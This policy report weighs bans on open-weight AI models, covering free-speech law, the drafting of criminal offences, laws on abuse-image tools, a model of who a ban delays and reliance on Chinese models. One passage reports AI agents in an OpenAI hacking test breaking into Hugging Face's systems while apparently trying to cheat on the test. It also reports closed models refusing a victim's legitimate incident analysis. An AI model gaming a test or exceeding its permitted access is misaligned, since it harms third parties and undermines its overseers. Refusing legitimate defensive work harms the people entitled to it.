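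People who think a ban on weights would be unconstitutional often rely on two cases about encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. In the 1990s, export rules made an exception to the freedom to publish by requiring a licence to post strong encryption software online.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code is expressive because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the government's licensing system was therefore a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The system was unlawful because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants no firm deadline or proper court review. But the court withdrew the decision later that year so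 that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and *Bernstein* never became binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law, and he challenged the export rules that restricted this. In his case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision still stands. The judges said the government may also consider what code does when it runs, and they applied intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

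These rulings may not extend to model weights, because people don't read weights to learn a programmer's ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are built from human expression and model it, so they have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" and receive strict scrutiny.

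Rozenshtein has the better argument about the files themselves. Researchers explain a model by writing a paper or publishing code, and a reader would learn very little from 1.56 terabytes of numbers.

An argument based on the model's output is harder to dismiss. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on Americans' right to receive ideas regardless of their source, and on developers' right to make editorial choices about training data and safeguards. The Supreme Court upheld a right like the first in 1965, when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's answer is not really a message from one person to another, though it accepts that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment.

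A court could uphold a ban even if weights are speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court decided a case against the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted online a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law was aimed at what the program did. They upheld the order even though many other sites already had copies.

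A ban on models that pass a defined test for carrying out cyberattacks would be similar. A ban on models that repeat Chinese censorship would restrict speech because of its content, and courts would probably strike it down. Officials who give both reasons for a single ban make it harder to defend.

Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs evidence that the harm is real and that the law would reduce it. For K3, it could point to the simulated network attack and argue that a ban on hosting would deter many casual offenders. A law like the Hawley bill, which covered harmless Chinese models along with dangerous ones, would be much harder to defend.

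A law requiring developers to get a licence before publishing would face the same objection as the encryption rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system, which seems wise. Going by *Bernstein*, these protections would include clear criteria, a short deadline for officials and quick review by a judge, none of which would stop the government from refusing to license a dangerous model.

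### The TikTok ruling

After the courts blocked the 2020 ban, Congress passed a law specifically about TikTok in 2024. It barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted that the government had an important interest in keeping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users.

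The ruling helps supporters of a ban on Chinese models because it allows Congress to treat a product differently when a foreign adversary controls it. But the Court's reason applies much better to Moonshot's own chatbot than to a copy of K3 on an American company's computers, which sends Moonshot no data. To ban such copies, Congress would need a different reason, such as hidden vulnerabilities, and some evidence for it. The justices also stressed that their decision was narrow, and a law that allowed no equivalent of a sale would be harsher than the one they upheld.

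### What a criminal offence would need

A criminal ban has to meet stricter standards than an export rule. The constitutional guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and courts can strike down one that is too vague. Prosecutors usually also have to prove that the defendant had a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or intent.

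Suppose Congress made it a crime to publish "any AI model capable of an autonomous cyberattack, or any model derived from one". An imaginary developer called Ana runs a small security company in Ohio. She downloads K3, deletes some of its parts, and fine-tunes the rest to find flaws in hospital software. She wants to publish the result so hospitals can use it.

Ana first has to work out whether her model is "capable". If her version completes the simulated network attack one time in ten, as K3 does, and she tests it five times, there is a 59 per cent chance that it will fail every time. She could then honestly conclude that her model is legal, while a prosecutor who paid for 100 attempts could show that it isn't. The law would need to name the test, the number of attempts and the passing score.

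"Derived" is just as hard to define. Ana's altered copy of K3 is clearly derived from it. But she could instead publish a small file containing only her changes, for people to combine with their own copies of K3, or use distillation to train a new, much smaller model on K3's answers. Neither file would contain any of K3's original weights. A law that covered every model trained on K3's answers might also criminalize someone who trained a model on ordinary web pages without knowing that K3 had written some of them.

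Requiring proof of knowledge would protect that person. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant had a rifle that could fire automatically, which made it an illegal machine gun. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could do this. A similar rule for models would make it hard to convict Ana, because she had tested hers and seen it fail. Congress could make the offence easier to prove by requiring only that she knew her model came from K3, if K3 was on a public list of banned models.

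Congress could also require prosecutors to prove intent to cause harm. Federal law already does something like this for bomb-making instructions, which it is a crime to distribute if you intend someone to use them for a violent federal crime, or if you know that the recipient plans to. The Atlantic Council similarly wants prosecutors to focus on "conduct, not code". An offence like this would be much easier to defend in court, and it would not cover Ana. But it would hardly be a ban, because most developers who publish dangerous models don't intend anyone to commit a crime, so it would not cover them either.

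A ban would need a separate rule for research. If the law exempted "legitimate research", Ana would have to guess whether a company that sells security advice qualifies. Registering approved testers would remove that uncertainty, but it would let officials decide who may study the models and could shut out independent critics.

The clearest offence would be to publish or host a model while knowing that it is on an official list or was made by altering a listed model. Registered testers would be exempt. The law would miss distilled models and anything that officials had not yet tested. It also could not punish anyone for publishing K3 in July 2026, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, though Congress could give hosts a deadline for deleting their copies. To stop the first release of a dangerous model, the law would have to make developers submit models for testing before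 they publish.

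## What has criminalising AI tools for sexual abuse imagery achieved?

Criminalising AI tools for sexual abuse imagery has so far achieved little that anyone can measure. Britain and the European Union have passed laws that cover the tools as well as the images, and these are the closest existing test of a ban on AI models. But Britain's offence for tools that make child sexual abuse images had not come into force by late August 2026, and the EU's ban did not apply until 2 December. The main American law covers publishing the images but not the tools. No study appears to have measured whether any of these laws deters offenders, and the newest ones are too recent for anyone to have done so.

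For now the laws are mainly useful as examples of how to write a ban. The British offence avoids most of the problems of definition that a ban on general models would have, because it covers tools with a single, unlawful purpose.

### Small image models

Offenders usually start with an ordinary image model. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, they train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the adapted model to others at a large profit. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, found a web page linking to adapted models depicting 128 named victims.

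The thresholds in California's vetoed bill and China's Announcement 48 are far too high to cover these models. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model from 2022, had about one billion parameters, and its developers reported about 150,000 hours of training time on Nvidia A100 chips. At a third of the chips' top speed, that is between 5 and 6 × 10²² operations. The 10²⁶ threshold in both measures is roughly 2,000 times higher, and China's threshold of two trillion parameters is also roughly 2,000 times the model's parameter count. Lowering either threshold enough to cover Stable Diffusion would also cover a huge number of harmless models.

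The adapted model is easier to prohibit than the model it started from, because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to own a model trained on images of child abuse, while the original may have millions of ordinary users.

### The British offences

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers model weights and websites. It should also cover a small file containing only the changes to a model, because the Act includes things that help someone create the images.

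Someone charged with possessing or supplying such a tool has to prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect, so prosecutors do not have to prove knowledge. This is tougher on defendants than the American rule in *Staples*, but easier to justify than it would be for a general model, since few people acquire a model trained on child abuse by accident. The Act also protects anyone who received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

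A hosting site commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the tool promptly once it finds out. Hugging Face would therefore not have to inspect every upload, but it would risk committing an offence if it ignored a warning from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF).

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers choose when most of its provisions start. They had set no date for this offence by 25 August, and it is unclear whether they have since. Several pornography offences in the same Act took effect on 6 November, according to The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026).

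Since 29 June 2026, a second British offence has covered "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of adults. Making or supplying one is a crime if a reasonable person would consider that the maker or supplier meant it for that use, but possessing one is not. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. The Home Office's guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), did not come out until 15 October.

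Britain's older laws also hindered safety testing of AI models. Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies could not legally test whether their own models would produce child abuse images, or faced serious legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed. The new Act lets ministers exempt approved testers through regulations, which Parliament must approve. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and the IWF as possible testers.

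### The EU ban and the American law

The EU added its ban to the AI Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes a ban on marketing, putting into service or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the ban covers systems designed for this purpose and some others whose providers could reasonably expect such output. The ban is therefore broader than the British offence for child abuse images.

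The AI Act relies more on fining companies than on criminal trials, and it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law still has to deal with offenders at home. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices. However, the ban applies to AI "systems", and the Act treats a model by itself as only a component of one, so someone who uploads only a model's weights could argue that they have not broken the ban.

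*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that lawmakers rushed the bans and ignored the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibitions. The European Commission had not proposed the bans. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces them to the negotiating positions of the Council and the Parliament in 2026, only months before the law passed. A slower review might have settled whether the bans cover model weights released on their own.

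In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to. They must also prove that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image depicts, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. Generating such an image and keeping it is not an offence under the Act, and neither is making the tool that generated it.

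Social media companies and similar platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025) concludes that the criminal penalties appear to apply to people who post the images, not to the platforms.

| | UK: child abuse image tools | UK: nudification tools | EU | US |
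|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying the tool | Making, adapting or supplying the tool | Marketing, putting into service or using the system | Publishing the image |
| Mental element | For possession or supply, the defendant must prove ignorance | What a reasonable person would think the tool was for | None, but intent can affect the fine | Knowledge; for fake images of adults, also harm or intent to harm |
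| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 years in prison, or 3 if the image shows a minor |
| Testing | Ministers can approve testers | Possessing a tool to test it is not an offence | The AI Act exempts most testing before release, but national law may forbid it | The Act does not restrict tools |
| Status | Not in force on 25 August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Criminal offence since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |

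### Images found and images made

The IWF confirmed 6,310 AI-generated child abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to Guardian figures reported in Al-Ahed News' *IWF Warns* (2026). Videos had already risen much faster. The government's factsheet reports 3,443 in 2025, an increase of 26,385 per cent, which means the IWF found 13 in 2024.

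These totals depend on where analysts look. In 2024 they found 3,512 images on a single dark-web site in 30 days, according to the Home Office's *Britain's leading the way protecting children from online predators*. That is more than three-quarters of the total for all of 2025.

The number of images may even have fallen in 2025. The factsheet gives a combined total of more than 15,000 AI images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figures and the 13 videos from 2024 leaves about 7,000 images for 2024, compared with 4,512 in 2025, though the combined total may include some images that analysts judged to be legal. Yet the number of reports more than doubled, from 199 to 426, in a comparison the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in November 2025. A single report can contain thousands of images, so reports can rise while the number of images falls.

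Even so, production has very probably grown. Better searching alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443, and AI video became much more realistic over the same period. The IWF's figures must also leave out a lot of material. Many detection systems look for the digital fingerprints of known images, so they miss newly generated ones. British border officers' quick scan of phones and laptops has the same weakness and would miss both a new image and the model that made it. Images that offenders make and keep at home may never reach the IWF.

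British law already prohibited the images throughout this period, so banning them was not enough to stop the growth. The figures can't show whether banning the tools would do better, because that offence was not yet in force. A fair test would compare the number of adapted models on offer before and after its start date, both on sites that British police can act against and on sites they cannot.

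### Convictions and hosting sites

Police in England and Wales arrest about 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences, and the number is rising, according to a Guardian report cited in UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*. The figure does not count AI cases separately, and the rise could come from more crime or better policing.

Courts were already convicting people for AI images under older laws. In October 2024, a judge in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offences that included making abuse images from photographs of real children. The new British offence would mainly help when police find an adapted model but no images, or catch someone who sells models to customers who make the images themselves.

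American prosecutors have also used the Take It Down Act. In 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty to charges that included publishing AI fakes, and prosecutors believed his was the first conviction under the act. A ban on possession would be harder to defend in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI images of children, because the Supreme Court has protected the private possession of obscene material since 1969. The judge let charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead, and the government appealed against the dismissal.

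Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, made the clearest change of any hosting site when it banned models depicting real people in May 2025. Pressure from payment processors was a large part of the reason. The news site 404 Media later reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face.

### General-purpose models

The British offence covering AI tools for making child abuse images would be a poor template for a ban on Kimi K3, which has many lawful uses. The government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", and prosecutors looking for an unlawful purpose would find it in some of K3's users but not in Moonshot, the model's developer.

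The offence could still be a template for a narrower law against people who adapt a general model for crime and sell the result. Britain has had a similar law for hacking tools since 2008. Under the Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to make a program intending someone to use it for a computer crime, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. Prosecutors have to prove the intent or belief, which makes sense because security companies need these tools too. A seller who advertised a version of K3 for breaking into banks could be guilty, while a researcher who published the same version for defenders probably would not be.

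The nudification offence is closer to a rule for general models, because a developer can avoid conviction by taking all reasonable steps against misuse. For an open-weight model, the outcome would depend almost entirely on what the developer did before release. A court might decide that filtering the training data and testing the model was enough, or that publishing the weights at all was unreasonable if the developer knew how easily the safeguards could be removed. Under the second reading, a law about nudification tools would also ban publishing some general image models.

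Britain's difficulty with testing also applies to more dangerous models. A government that made it a crime to possess a model that could help build a biological weapon would need to exempt testers from the day the law took effect.

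## Would a ban reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

A ban would probably reduce some harm and move some elsewhere. It would deter many casual offenders, who have few other ways to get a capable model, but organised criminals and hostile states would turn to foreign hosts or copies they already have. It would also take a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems. The effect on total harm would depend on how many people are in each group and what they do with a model, which nobody has measured for any open-weight model.

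The economic cost of a ban is easier to see, because American companies already use Chinese open models heavily and would usually have to pay more to replace them.

### Where attackers would go

The main argument against prohibition is that criminals would ignore it. A hospital's security team would delete Kimi K3 to comply with the law, but a ransomware gang would download it from a Chinese site, keep a copy it already had, or use a closed model through stolen accounts. A ban could therefore increase harm, because the hospital would lose a defensive tool while the gang remained as dangerous as before.

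These routes are realistic. Moonshot allegedly used fake accounts to access Claude on a large scale, and a criminal gang would need far fewer accounts. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), citing public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban would have hindered the attacker only if they depended on an American host.

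Some of these routes are worse for the public than others. If a criminal gives up a private copy of K3 and turns to Claude, the company running the service can notice the abuse and close the account, but a criminal who moves to a foreign cloud provider becomes harder to catch.

Supporters of a ban reply that it doesn't have to stop everyone to reduce harm. A few months' delay gives software makers time to fix flaws, and the extra effort deters people who are only slightly interested, as it did when British internet providers blocked many piracy sites at once. Fewer attackers would also leave the police with fewer cases to investigate.

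Both arguments can be right about different people. To decide between them, a government needs to know who gets delayed, and by how much.

### A model of who gets delayed

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of that question. A laboratory has finished an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can do one of four things:

- keep the weights and control access
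- give selected defenders early access, then publish the weights
- publish the weights with safeguards
- publish the weights with minimal restrictions

A ban on publishing would force the laboratory to choose the first.

The effect of a ban depends on how three groups respond. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised gangs, will look for a substitute if they can't get this model. Opportunistic adversaries act only when access is easy. Defenders, who are scattered software maintainers and organisations, will also look for a substitute.

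Each searching group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment, which Commey expresses as a yearly rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline case, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who wait about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 1.43. Opportunistic adversaries don't search, and controlled access cuts the harm they do each year by 96 per cent.

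In Commey's model, harm at any moment depends on the gap between what attackers and defenders can do. The gap widens when sophisticated adversaries get a capable model and narrows when defenders do. It narrows further when many defenders take part, since they know different software and work in different places. Harm rises disproportionately as the gap widens. Commey then adds harm from opportunistic misuse and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses from publication, and subtracts benefits such as privacy and competition.

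The model also counts the near future more heavily than the distant future, using a discount rate, ρ, of 0.35 a year. Under restriction, a group's total discounted access to the capability is

λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ)).

With the baseline numbers, sophisticated adversaries get about 2.09 years of discounted access under restriction and defenders about 1.90, compared with 2.86 for anyone who had the model from the start. Adversaries therefore lose about nine months and defenders about eleven. Stated precisely, the displacement argument is that defenders lose more than adversaries whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

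That result leaves out opportunistic adversaries and irreversible losses, so it does not by itself make publication the better choice. With everything included, early access for defenders followed by publication ranks first in the baseline. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, followed by controlled access and, last, publication with minimal restrictions.

The early-access period helps only if defenders install their protection before adversaries find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take an average of two years and adversaries an average of three months. A one-year early-access period then has an 11 per cent chance of working, and extending it indefinitely would barely raise that chance.

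### Conditions that reverse the result

Publication can help attackers more than defenders if the defenders already have good substitutes. When Commey sets the yearly rate of finding substitutes at 0.2 for sophisticated adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders over one year. Adversaries can also gain more if a model is much better suited to attack. If it is five times as useful to them as to defenders, they gain slightly more from publication even when they find substitutes four times as fast.

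If opportunistic misuse is heavy or an irreversible loss is large enough, controlled access can be better than publication no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Large benefits to ordinary users can favour publication even when substitutes are scarce.

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimally restricted publication in 7 per cent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 32 per cent of combinations when Commey widened the range of assumptions, and in 8 per cent when Commey narrowed it.

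In this model, the amount of opportunistic misuse affects the case for controlled access more than how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access came out ahead in 2.5 per cent of the combinations of assumptions with the least opportunistic misuse and 38 per cent of those with the most. Its share was 25 per cent where adversaries found substitutes most slowly and 13 per cent where they found them fastest. Much of the public argument, however, is about whether states and gangs would evade a ban.

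All the inputs to Commey's model are assumptions. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute and how much harm comes from people who act only because an AI model is public. Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but Moonshot's release of K3 gave both groups the same substitute on the same day.

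A ban on K3 now would be closer to a case that Commey treats separately, in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model. In that case, a restriction has no effect on the state, and the irreversible part of the loss has already happened. The ban would be worthwhile only if it prevented enough casual crime to make up for what defenders and other lawful users would lose.

### An illustration with invented numbers

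Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a developer publish a model that is good at hacking, and it compares how things would stand a year later with and without publication. Using invented numbers, suppose criminal gangs find substitutes for the model at a rate of 2 a year, hospitals find them at a rate of 0.5 a year, and casual offenders never find one.

| Group | Have a substitute after a year anyway | Gain the ability through publication | Yearly effect of each | Yearly total |
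|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gangs | 17.3 | 2.7 | $10 million of damage | $27 million of damage |
| 1,000 hospitals | 393 | 607 | $100,000 of damage prevented | $61 million prevented |
| 2,000 casual offenders | 0 | 2,000 | $20,000 of damage | $40 million of damage |

Publication would cause $67 million of damage a year and prevent $61 million, so a ban would be better by $6 million. If safeguards deterred half of the casual offenders, publication would be better by $14 million. If publication also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $20 billion disaster, its expected annual cost would rise by $20 million, and the ban would again be better by $6 million.

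About 17 of the 20 gangs evade the ban in all three versions. Their evasion therefore can't settle whether a ban would reduce harm or move it elsewhere, although opponents of a ban mention it more than any other fact.

The middle version depends on safeguards that people can remove. The two House committees say that removing them from the latest model by Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That expense would discourage a teenager but do little to deter a gang. Once somebody publishes a copy without the safeguards, though, the teenager can download it.

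### The Open-Weight Paradox

A stronger version of the displacement argument is that restriction moves AI use to places where governments can see less of it. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes this case in *The Open Weight Paradox*. If governments restrict open models without providing a supervised alternative, he expects employees to use AI secretly, poorer countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and customers to move to providers outside Western rules. He would prefer controls built into AI chips, so that a chip could prove what kind of work it had done.

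His historical cases show that people evade restrictions. They say much less about whether evasion cancels out the benefit.

His best comparison is the American controls on encryption software in the 1990s, since model weights are also easy to copy. The controls failed to contain the software, but encryption, unlike a large model, ran on ordinary computers. The controls' failure also doesn't show that they made encryption more dangerous. The Atlantic Council adds that Linux and Bitcoin also caused alarm in the technology world and Washington in the past. It notes that the campaigns against encryption and Bitcoin never produced an outright ban, so they can't show what a ban would do.

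Gomes also cites chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is over 5,000 chips, enough to run about 80 copies of K3 at the 64 chips per copy that Moonshot recommends. This is good evidence that well-organised groups can get around export controls. It also counts against Gomes's own proposal, which depends on governments keeping track of chips.

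A 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner suggests that some people keep using AI tools after a ban. It found that 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But those employees were breaking a company rule and didn't risk prison. The figure also counts organisations rather than people, so it doesn't show how many employees obeyed.

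The paper's other two comparisons are about the alternative to a ban. Gomes argues that the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, works reasonably well for physical goods but less well for software. He uses international nuclear inspections as a model for an AI agency. Both comparisons support his preference for controlling hardware, but neither is an example of restriction making a technology less safe.

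He is more convincing about dependence. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the graphics chips that AI models use. Much of the world therefore can't train a leading model, and downloading one is the main way governments and companies there can run their own. An international ban on publishing models would take that option away, but a ban only in the United States would not stop a ministry in Kenya from downloading K3.

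A more direct test came in June 2026, when US government restrictions made two closed models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, unavailable. The newspaper Dawn reported that interest in open models, especially Chinese ones, then grew among customers who no longer wanted to depend on one supplier. The restrictions pushed at least some people towards models that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

The size of that effect is unclear. On OpenRouter, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 per cent in January to 33 per cent in June, but the government did not send its order until 12 June. Most of the fall must have had other causes, probably including price.

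Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He claims that displacement may offset this gain if governments offer no supervised alternative. That is reasonable, but he compares restrictions available today with chip controls that are mostly still in development. Even if every new chip had such controls, older chips would run without them for years.

### The Hugging Face breach

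In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was running internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and according to Uren, the agents were trying to cheat on one of the tests. OpenAI later investigated and identified an unreleased research model, IM1, as the main driver of the attack.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to help interpret its log of the attack, which meant giving a model real attack commands, malicious code, and traces of the systems the attackers used to control their tools. The company first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim investigating a break-in from someone planning one. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

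Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the sensitive logs inside the company. Agents using the model reconstructed the order of events, listed signs of intrusion to look for elsewhere, identified the passwords and keys that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours when it would usually have taken days.

This one case shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open model can be good enough to use instead. It is evidence against the claim that closed models will always meet defenders' needs.

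This case can't show how often this happens. Commey points out that nobody measured how long the providers would have taken to lift the refusals, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the success. The company might have done almost as well with another open model, or with ordinary software and a few engineers working long hours. The account of the investigation also comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.

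The case also doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. Commey suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode for identified responders, or that important organisations could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on closed services and having a tested fallback. These arrangements would suit a power company that had planned ahead, but a small company not on any list of approved responders would still be better off with a model it could download the same day.

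### American use of Chinese models

Most public figures on usage come from OpenRouter. Chinese open models' share of global usage on the platform rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some months of 2025, according to a study of 100 trillion tokens reported in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Their share averaged about 13 per cent over 2025.

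*America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports, from the House committees' investigation, that by August 2026, 60 per cent of token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* attributes 60 per cent to Chinese models alone. If both describe the same data, eWeek has probably equated "open-weight" with "Chinese", and the Chinese share is between 30 and 60 per cent.

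The figure does not represent American business as a whole. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* cautions that OpenRouter attracts cost-conscious independent developers and start-ups more than large companies. But OpenRouter's data also leave out models that companies run on their own machines, so they could understate use.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and they summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything.

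DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months. The House committees see this as a warning and compare Chinese models with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. By this reasoning, banning the models early would cost less than banning them later.

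The comparison is only partly fair. Removing a model doesn't involve physical work on radio masts, and companies often use several models and switch between them. The Chinese government also can't withdraw weights that an American company has already downloaded, though a Chinese developer could stop publishing new versions or demand payment under a new licence. But people can rename and adapt a model and build it into other products, so a company may not know it has one to remove.

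### Prices and competition

Estimates of the price difference between Chinese and American models vary widely. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) says Chinese models are up to 50 times cheaper, while the House report says American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Sinolytics compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, which costs $25, or about 89 times as much.

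That last comparison sets a small, cheap model against one of the most expensive. More typically, Chinese open models are 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models, according to OpenRouter's data team. The difference can be smaller still for the strongest Chinese models. At the $15 that most hosts charged on release day, K3 cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8.

A start-up that generates a billion output tokens a month would pay $280 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, $15,000 for K3 or $25,000 for Opus 4.8, before the cost of input tokens. If the cheapest model is good enough for the start-up's work, losing it to a ban could ruin the business. If the start-up needs a model like K3, a ban would hurt the business but might not ruin it. Prices per token can also understate the cost of using a weaker model, which may need more attempts to finish the same task.

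The cost would also depend on what the ban covered. If it covered only Chinese models, companies could use American open models from Nvidia, Meta or Thinking Machines, a start-up that released its first in July 2026. Uren thinks these aren't as good as the Chinese ones. A ban on all powerful open models would leave only closed services for the most demanding work, and their providers would have less reason to keep prices down.

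The start-ups that wrote to the administration in July called a loss of access "a tax on intelligence" that their foreign competitors would not face. Their letter included a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, where AI start-ups are probably more common than in the economy as a whole. The survey roughly indicates how many of these companies a ban would affect, but not how many would fail.

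Under a ban, outside researchers would lose the ability to examine a model's internal workings or rerun an old experiment on exactly the same version, since both require the weights. An exemption for approved laboratories would preserve some of this work, but a graduate student might struggle to get approval. Prices don't capture this loss, and nobody seems to have estimated its size.

### Commercial interests

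Closed developers would gain customers from a ban. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) explains that the businesses of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google depend on controlling their best models' weights. A free competitor limits what they can charge. Commey notes that a laboratory keeps the income from restricting a model whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so it may favour more restriction than is good for the public.

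Publishers of open models can have the opposite bias. Publishing a model can win users, undermine a competitor's product or establish a technical standard, while other people bear the harm from any misuse. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving away the weights, selling the services around them and profiting from the dependence that follows. Meta acknowledged that it would benefit if many people built on Llama. Cloud companies can make money whether models are open or closed.

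Commentators have interests too. A partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI wrote the Atlantic Council's article against a ban. The House committees are investigating Chinese companies for political as well as technical reasons, although their chairmen acknowledged in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that Chinese models can perform competitively, cost less and allow more customisation.

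The committees have proposed letting American open-model developers train on the outputs of leading closed models, which would test the closed laboratories' position. A ban on Chinese models would then hurt American businesses less, because they would have better domestic replacements. But the proposal would also create new competitors for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Uren expects both companies' lobbyists to hate it.

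## What can a government coordinate after a model is public?

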